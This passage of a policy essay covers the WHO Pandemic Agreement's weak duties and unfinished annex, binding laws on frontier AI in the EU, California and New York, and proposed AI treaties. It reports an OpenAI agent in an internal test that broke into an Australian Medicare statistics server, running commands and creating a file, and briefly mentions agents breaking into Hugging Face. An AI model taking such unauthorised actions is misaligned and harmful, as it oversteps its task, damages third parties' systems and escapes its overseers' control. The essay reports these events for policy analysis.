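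The remaining duty on prevention is heavily qualified. Each party must have a prevention plan, but in accordance with its own law, circumstances, priorities and resources. A government that does very little can nearly always cite one of these to justify this. The negotiators also replaced a duty to oversee experiments that make pathogens more dangerous with a general duty on laboratory safety, and dropped a promise to give the WHO rapid access to outbreak areas.

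The positions were reversed on technology transfer. Developing countries wanted ways to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis, while the European Union, Switzerland and others with large drug industries insisted that sharing be voluntary. A footnote in the final text defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken", so a company can refuse. Governments keep their right under World Trade Organization rules to license a patented medicine without the owner's consent. That helps a country with a factory that can copy the product, but a patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know to make a vaccine.

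Developing countries also failed to get a new fund. They got a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which will analyse needs, list sources of money and seek voluntary contributions. This is much less than they got from the Montreal Protocol's fund.

Deol and colleagues report that negotiators replaced the word "compliance" with "monitoring implementation". Each party will assess its own readiness and submit reports. According to the adopted text, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), a dispute between two parties goes to arbitration only if both agree in writing.

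### The clause on national law

Article 22 states that nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's laws or policies. It adds that the WHO cannot require states to ban travellers, make vaccination compulsory or impose lockdowns. Sheerah and colleagues describe the fear behind this clause, that the treaty would let the WHO override national health law. The zero draft's articles on national measures gave the WHO no such power either, so supporters of a strong treaty lost very little from the clause's inclusion.

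The clause in Article 22 limits what WHO officials can do but leaves states free to make promises to one another. The agreement could therefore also have included a firm duty to legislate, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, without giving WHO officials any authority over parliaments.

The negotiators did not include such a duty. The clearest passage on legislation says that each party "should review and consider amending, as appropriate," its laws on technology transfer. Each party is to bring its pathogen-sharing rules into line "as it deems appropriate", whereas the zero draft would have required effective legislative or other measures. A few duties are firmer. For example, each party must develop a policy on attaching access conditions to publicly funded research, though it can choose the conditions and need not put them in a statute.

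The agreement therefore requires hardly any new law from the countries that ratify it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a treaty will prompt legislatures to act, and removing Article 22 would not solve it.

### The unfinished annex

The annex concerns pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return, companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its production. It would donate at least 10% of its production and make the rest of the 20% available at affordable prices.

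Manufacturers produced roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, the WHO would have had access to about 2.2 billion doses that year. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had delivered only about 1 billion by mid-January 2022. If companies making half of the doses had stayed out, the WHO's share would have fallen to 1.1 billion, hardly more than COVAX delivered, and the main benefit would have been getting doses earlier. The agreement leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex.

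The hardest problem is holding companies to the bargain once a sequence is public. In January 2020, Moderna finalized its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, without needing a physical sample. The zero draft treated the production of any pandemic vaccine as use of the shared pathogen, whatever material or information the company had worked from, but the final text has no such rule.

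Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Open databases are quick and familiar to scientists, but anonymous users can't be asked to share vaccines in return. The Africa Group proposes a "federated model", in which countries or regions keep control of samples and data. Manufacturers would have to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access.

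Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Pakistan's argument that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". Indonesia, which had withheld bird flu samples in the 2000s over the same issue, told the meeting that no country wants to depend on charity. Extra paperwork under the federated model could delay research in the first days of an outbreak, when time matters most. One compromise would be to leave sequences open but have companies sign contracts in advance, perhaps as a condition of selling to governments. This would require purchasing rules in the large markets, where governments have been least willing to accept binding terms.

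Under the resolution published by WHO (2025), a working group was to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. The group did not finish in time. *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (Africa Global Village, 2026) reports that in early May members agreed to seek an extension to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if they finished early. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

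A ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats the target of May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March.

As of December 2026, the agreement has no signatures or ratifications. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The WHO's tobacco convention, which needed 40, took effect about 20 months after opening for signature. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029 if the Assembly adopts the annex on time. The Conference of the Parties would first meet within a year of that, and would not consider the mechanism for supporting implementation until its second meeting.

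### The amended Regulations and the American exit

Meanwhile, states have strengthened the older Regulations through amendments adopted in 2024, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments create a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to have a national authority for the Regulations, adjusting its laws where appropriate. This duty is modest, but it already applies in most countries and did not need 60 governments to ratify it.

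A government can still reject the amendments, in which case it stays bound by the earlier version. The United States did so in July 2025, saying the amendments threatened its right to make its own health policy, and Italy also rejected them. Canada accepted them, and they took effect there in May 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, and the US government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. American negotiators also stopped taking part in the pandemic talks. Deol and colleagues regard the agreement's adoption four months after the order as proof that other countries would go ahead anyway. Those countries did adopt the text, but carrying it out will be harder. The United States had been one of the WHO's largest donors, and members approved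 a 2026–2027 budget of $4.2 billion, 21% below the original proposal. The same secretariat has to support both the Regulations and the new agreement.

The American absence also matters for vaccine supply. An American company could voluntarily sign a contract with the WHO, but the US government could block exports in an emergency without breaching an agreement it never joined. Parties to the agreement might do the same, since the adopted text only recognises that emergency trade measures should be targeted and temporary.

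### Too weak or too strong

Some opponents still regard the agreement as a threat to sovereignty. Rebel News, a right-wing Canadian outlet, acknowledges that Article 22 rules out vaccination mandates and lockdowns imposed by the WHO, but objects that Canada's cabinet could ratify the agreement without a vote in Parliament. Government policy requires only that a treaty lie before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days. This is a fair criticism, but it applies to every treaty Canada ratifies. Any new legal duty for citizens or companies would also generally require an act of Parliament, so members would still vote on it.

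The evidence better supports critics who find the text too weak. Experience with the International Health Regulations has shown that states neglect binding health duties when they face no consequences, and the new agreement adds no penalties or assured funding.

Defenders of the Pandemic Agreement reply that its members can strengthen it over time. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told negotiators in November that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", only one that works and that members can strengthen with experience. Governments did strengthen the ozone treaties in this way, but the Pandemic Agreement's rules make that harder. An amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and then binds only those that accept it, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The Conference of the Parties can use a faster procedure for technical annexes, which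 take effect after six months for every party that does not object. This procedure would suit laboratory standards or reporting forms, but stronger duties to spend money or share technology would need new consent from the governments that resisted them before.

### Proposals for independent monitoring

Deol and colleagues want states to begin monitoring now, before the agreement is in force, by combining self-reports with independent review. Their framework covers national planning, financing, health systems, research, and resource sharing. Ortiz-Millán summarises a more demanding plan by Kavanagh and colleagues, in which independent rapporteurs would investigate complaints from states and individuals, and campaign groups and academics would submit "shadow reports" alongside the official ones. States could also bring formal disputes and withdraw benefits from a party that broke the rules.

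Much of the Kavanagh plan would be hard to fit into the adopted text. Parties must agree on the mechanism's rules by consensus, so a single government could block investigative visits. But nobody needs permission to write a shadow report, and the agreement requires the secretariat to publish the official reports, subject to confidentiality rules. A university could compare a government's report with that government's budget and laws, and give the results to journalists and members of parliament.

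Sheerah and colleagues describe a proposal by Faviero and colleagues that would go further by linking compliance to the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of each economy. Finance ministries would pay attention to that. But it could raise borrowing costs for a poor country that was willing to comply but could not afford to, leaving it with even less money for laboratories.

Independent monitors would also have to measure how governments act in an emergency, since the experience of 2020 suggests that counting plans and laboratories reveals little about this. Monitors could record how many days passed between the first unusual cases and the report to the WHO, or how quickly a ministry shared samples. Small outbreaks happen every year, so monitors could collect these data without waiting for a pandemic. The zero draft would also have required countries to hold joint exercises every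 two years to find gaps in their response. The final text dropped that requirement, but groups of willing states could hold such exercises now.

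## Advanced AI under existing law

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force, but the European Union and California already have binding laws on the most capable AI models. Catastrophic risk from AI is therefore partly regulated, even without a worldwide treaty. The main remaining gap is that these laws require companies to assess and disclose risks but give governments little power to stop a dangerous project before release. It is also too early to tell how strictly governments will enforce them.

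### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

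These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) object in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Act does not directly address human extinction. Its binding articles do not, but its preamble mentions weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025, which includes assessing the risk of losing control of a model.

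### California's SB 53 and SB 813

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

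These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, according to AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

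California's SB 53 lets the state enforce the safety framework a company publishes, but the company decides what the framework promises. The company can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can then see that the company lowered its standards, but the state cannot make it restore them.

The penalty is also small. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A bill analysis by the California Legislature shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while an EU fine could reach $600 million. If postponing a release would cost that company $50 million, California's fine alone would give it little reason to wait.

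An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI models. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. California has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first of these organisations. Newsom also signed a bill creating a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

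Independent audits of AI companies may be expensive. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the agents. An auditor that depends on a company for both money and tools is in a weak position to criticise it.

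### New York, Illinois and China

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed covered only harms that were a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's law, which also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. New York gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the Act's strongest provision.

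Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws among those that a federal bill would replace.

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, but mainly to control public services and their content. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend services that break the rules and block foreign ones. The rules exempt research and development that is not offered to the Chinese public. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control over AI and AI assistance with weapons, but it is only guidance. The Chinese government could probably stop any domestic company's project whatever these texts say, but other countries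 could not rely on it to do so.

### Fifty victims or 800 million

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Rhodes and Kemp's 10% threshold, over 800 million deaths, is at least 16 million times SB 53's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The property figure is less than 0.001% of annual world economic output. The EU has no numerical threshold for harm.

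A low threshold still covers larger disasters, and it has the practical advantage that officials can learn from accidents with 50 victims, which do happen. But SB 53 sets the same duties and the same maximum fine for all risks above its threshold, whether a developer's model might injure 51 people or kill everyone.

The definition is also narrow despite its low numerical thresholds, because the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A disaster that built up gradually, as many companies' models took over decisions from people, might never involve a single incident of this kind.

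### What the laws do not cover

The table shows how four of these laws treat the activities that matter most for a catastrophe.

| Law | Internal use before release | Military systems | Developers elsewhere | Power to stop a project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Largely exempt | Exempt if exclusively military | Covered if they supply the EU market | Can remove a model from the EU market |
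| California SB 53 | Confidential summaries to the state | Lawful federal activity exempt | Covered only if the state can reach them | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework, but no approval needed | No power over federal programmes | Covered only if they operate in New York | None |
| China's 2023 measures | Exempt | Not covered | Can block their services | Can suspend a public service |

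The most serious omission in existing law is companies' internal use of their models. A company may use a model for months before release to write software or help develop its next model, with fewer safeguards than the released version will have. California at least requires companies to send officials summaries of the risks, but the officials have no power to approve or reject the use.

The military exemptions exclude some of the systems most likely to control weapons. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy but do not set safety rules for the models trained on them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026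 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The fight over a federal law

Congress has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, and much of the debate in Washington has been about whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

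A president cannot repeal a state law by order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026 while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The 2024 act mainly concerned discrimination, so replacing it was not a retreat on catastrophic risk.

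The computer industry's trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a safety law for a few large developers would cost.

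The most detailed federal proposal came from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their draft of June 2026 used California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have needed an independent audit every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

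The two members introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would allow stricter state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the rewrite. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, but Democrats will then control both houses and can reintroduce it.

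Democrats have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In May 2026 the administration was itself considering requiring government clearance before some models are released, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

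The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much less demanding. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, so a company can drop its auditor without breaking the law. If a company misled customers about keeping its promises, however, the Federal Trade Commission could act against it for making deceptive claims.

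### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

An incident in Australia shows how these laws work in practice. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on its own) entered a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

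OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

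Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. The government had not detected the intrusion on its own.

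California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and breaking into a statistics server does not clearly qualify. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have ended by 27 August, two weeks before Australia heard. The report would have gone to California, which may pass such reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

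The EU's reporting duty would probably not have helped a European government in the same position either. The AI Act largely does not cover unreleased models, and reading some statistics files is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

That left Australia's ordinary criminal law. Its Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data with up to two years in prison, and it can apply to an intrusion launched from abroad. But the offence requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Software is not a person, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. Prosecutors could argue that the company's culture tolerated such intrusions, but an instruction to look up medical spending is weak evidence of that. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the government said it would consider whether to refer the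 case to police and whether existing law is "fit for purpose".

Australia set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency and decided to move the portal's data to a safer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese protested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A civil suit would recover little because the damage was small. No Australian regulator could order OpenAI to stop similar tests in the United States.

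Ministers called the impact relatively minor, and it was far from a catastrophe. But a company lost control of an agent and took weeks to notice, and a law that applies only after people have died gives regulators no information about such failures. Aviation authorities require reports of near misses for this reason. Australia expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. That legislation could require any company selling AI services in Australia to notify the victim of an intrusion within a few days, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to comply.

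### Whether states already have to regulate AI

Australia might also ask whether the United States should have regulated OpenAI more strictly in the first place. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, but the risk is not zero and the harm would be irreversible.
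2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm.
3. This principle now applies beyond the environment, and it requires states to act instead of merely permitting them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.
5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and pass laws to control it, even if the victims would be abroad.

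If this is right, no new treaty is needed to create the duty, and human rights courts and committees could already hear complaints. The duty would not bind companies directly, because human rights law places duties on states.

The claim about precaution goes further than most international courts have. The usual wording comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which concerns environmental damage and is not itself binding. Druzin and colleagues point to similar rules on food, chemicals and biotechnology, and to European courts that apply the principle to public health. They also acknowledge a WTO panel's observation in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general or customary rule.

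The best support cited for a duty to act is a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber said that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Many researchers' warnings about AI would meet that standard, but the chamber was interpreting the law of the sea, which has its own rules on precaution.

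The cases on the right to life are also less helpful than they look. Druzin and colleagues cite the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Billy v. Australia* (2022), which considered how rising seas might threaten islanders' lives 10 to 15 years later. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because it still had time to protect the islanders. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people. But experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier, so the danger was far better established than the risk of extinction from AI.

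### What a court could enforce

Even if a court accepted the duty, it would have to decide whether a government had done enough, although nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is or which precautions would prevent it. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, and the European court gives states considerable freedom to choose their methods. A government could claim that a law like SB 53 meets the duty. In cases about threats to particular people, the European court has also required a "real and immediate risk" to life, a test that a disputed future danger would probably fail.

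A supporter can reply that a court can ask, without estimating the probability of extinction, whether the state assessed the danger, whether any official supervises the most dangerous work, and whether developers must take precautions. European judgments on hazardous industries already require rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget. The court did not tell Switzerland what the budget should be. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice also treated the duty to regulate as one of careful conduct.

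This reply works well against a government that has done nothing. It would not give a court a basis for choosing between disclosure rules and a ban on training larger models, whereas judges in climate cases could rely on measured emissions and an agreed temperature goal. Druzin and colleagues also suggest that states should keep an AI product off the market until its potential effects are fully understood, a test few new technologies could pass. This would also reverse the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

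Critics of precaution also argue that it sacrifices certain benefits to avoid speculative harms. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, thinks regulators should wait until they know more. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the least costly means, which favours trying audits and incident reports before a general halt.

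Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle for the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but does not accept complaints from individuals under it. China has signed that treaty but not ratified it. Neither country belongs to the European human rights system. A complaint is therefore more likely to reach a court in a country that hosts few frontier developers and could do little about the largest ones.

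The precautionary principle may be more useful to a government that wants to regulate than to someone trying to make a government regulate. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a state may base a health measure on a minority scientific opinion from qualified sources. A country that restricted a foreign AI model could use similar reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, without proving that most experts expect a catastrophe.

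## Proposed treaties on advanced AI

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the two years of negotiations (TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention is about rights and democracy, and it would do little to stop a company from building a model that nobody could control. Researchers have proposed stricter treaties to prevent this, but no government appears to have sponsored any of them.

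### The Council of Europe convention

The convention requires each party to make sure AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine elections or the courts. Parties must assess and reduce risks, supervise the systems, and give people a way to complain. They can use legislation or other measures, depending on how severe and likely the harm is, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

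These duties apply fully to public bodies and to companies working for them. For other companies, a government may apply the same duties or address the risks another way. The convention could therefore cover frontier developers, but only where a country decides that it should (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*).

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A developer could lose control of a model during training or internal use, and this exemption may cover much of that work. The convention sets no level of risk at which work must stop. Each party must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, but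 decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

The signatories include the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Armenia signed in January 2026 (Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026)), when the convention was not yet in force. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Parliament approved EU accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, which left the final decision to the EU's governments (SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). The EU's ratification would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. China took no part in the talks, so it can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if the existing parties agree to invite it.

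### A treaty that pauses dangerous projects

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and then wrote their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. One of the earliest proposals was a 2023 draft that would have capped training at 10^21 calculations, one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The conditional treaty has no fixed cap and works in three steps:

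1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, agree on an amount of training computation above which a project needs supervision.
2. Above that threshold, the institutes test the model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes decide that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the government responsible must make sure that development pauses.

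The amount of computation a project uses determines only whether the institutes examine it. They then judge whether the risk, which may come from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, warrants a pause. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

The proposal does not settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, so work on every model above the threshold might have to stop if developers had to prove safety. If the institutes had to prove danger, projects with uncertain risks would continue. Test results can be hard to interpret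 because a model that answers hard questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. One researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite suggests controlled trials with non-experts, which would give much more convincing evidence but take longer.

The institutes might also disagree. For security reasons, the American institute would probably run the most intrusive tests of American models, and other countries would have to accept its results. That institute is part of a government that may want its own companies to win. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name and gave it a larger role in promoting American industry. A treaty could let foreign experts observe the tests, although developers would worry about their trade secrets.

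### A treaty that bans superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose stopping development much earlier. They have published a treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. They have also published a related plan as a conference paper.

The website draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished model for that, so the draft limits what developers need to build one: computation, chips and research. It sets these limits on training:

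| Calculations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance; an international agency may monitor, pause or refuse the project |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, when training an existing model further | Banned |

The limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 calculations. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. The agency's council could also allow larger projects, for instance in medicine or self-driving cars, by a two-thirds vote.

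Chips are the second target. Parties would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a facility declared to the agency. Private owners could keep their chips, but the agency would monitor their use, and owners would have to switch off any chips it could not monitor well enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would restrict research because its limits on training would otherwise stop working. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is below the level the treaty would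 ban. The treaty would restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, on alternatives to machine learning and on better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's agency had banned.

In the United States, such a ban could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the question.

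Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could take "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence. These would preferably start with sanctions, but the draft also permits sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The draft cites the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, but training a model is not an armed attack, just as running a careless laboratory is not. A country with nuclear weapons might also retaliate.

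A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This requirement goes further than earlier arms treaties. It might discourage a government that had lost a vote from leaving, but a government determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse to hand anything over.

The two MIRI texts differ on who would be in charge. The website draft has a fifteen-member council on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the council would start with only the United States and China as members. That is more realistic, but if the two decided by majority vote, either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

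### Principles first, protocols later

A framework convention would require much less at the start. Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, propose one with three goals: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making decisions about it legitimately. They list nine possible protocols and would begin with one on safety, which sorts AI systems into four tiers.

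- Negligible risk: each country decides whether to regulate.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop it until adequate safety measures exist.

The "tolerable" tier is stricter than it sounds, because no company or government would be allowed to build such a system alone. Scholefield and colleagues disagree with this part and would not exempt an international laboratory from their treaty.

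In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention because it might keep rival groups of countries in one system. Without one, they suggest, the United States and its allies could make a treaty on model safety while China leads developing countries in another that promises a share of the benefits. A single convention could contain general commitments on both subjects and leave the details to protocols.

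Scholefield and colleagues also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They would put specific duties into the first text wherever states already agree, and name the planned protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. Deadlines would help, but governments can miss them. The first binding limits came two years after the ozone convention and five years after the climate convention. A government could also ratify a framework convention on AI and then refuse every protocol, as the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

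The treaties would require very different national laws.

| Treaty | Laws a party would need |
| --- | --- |
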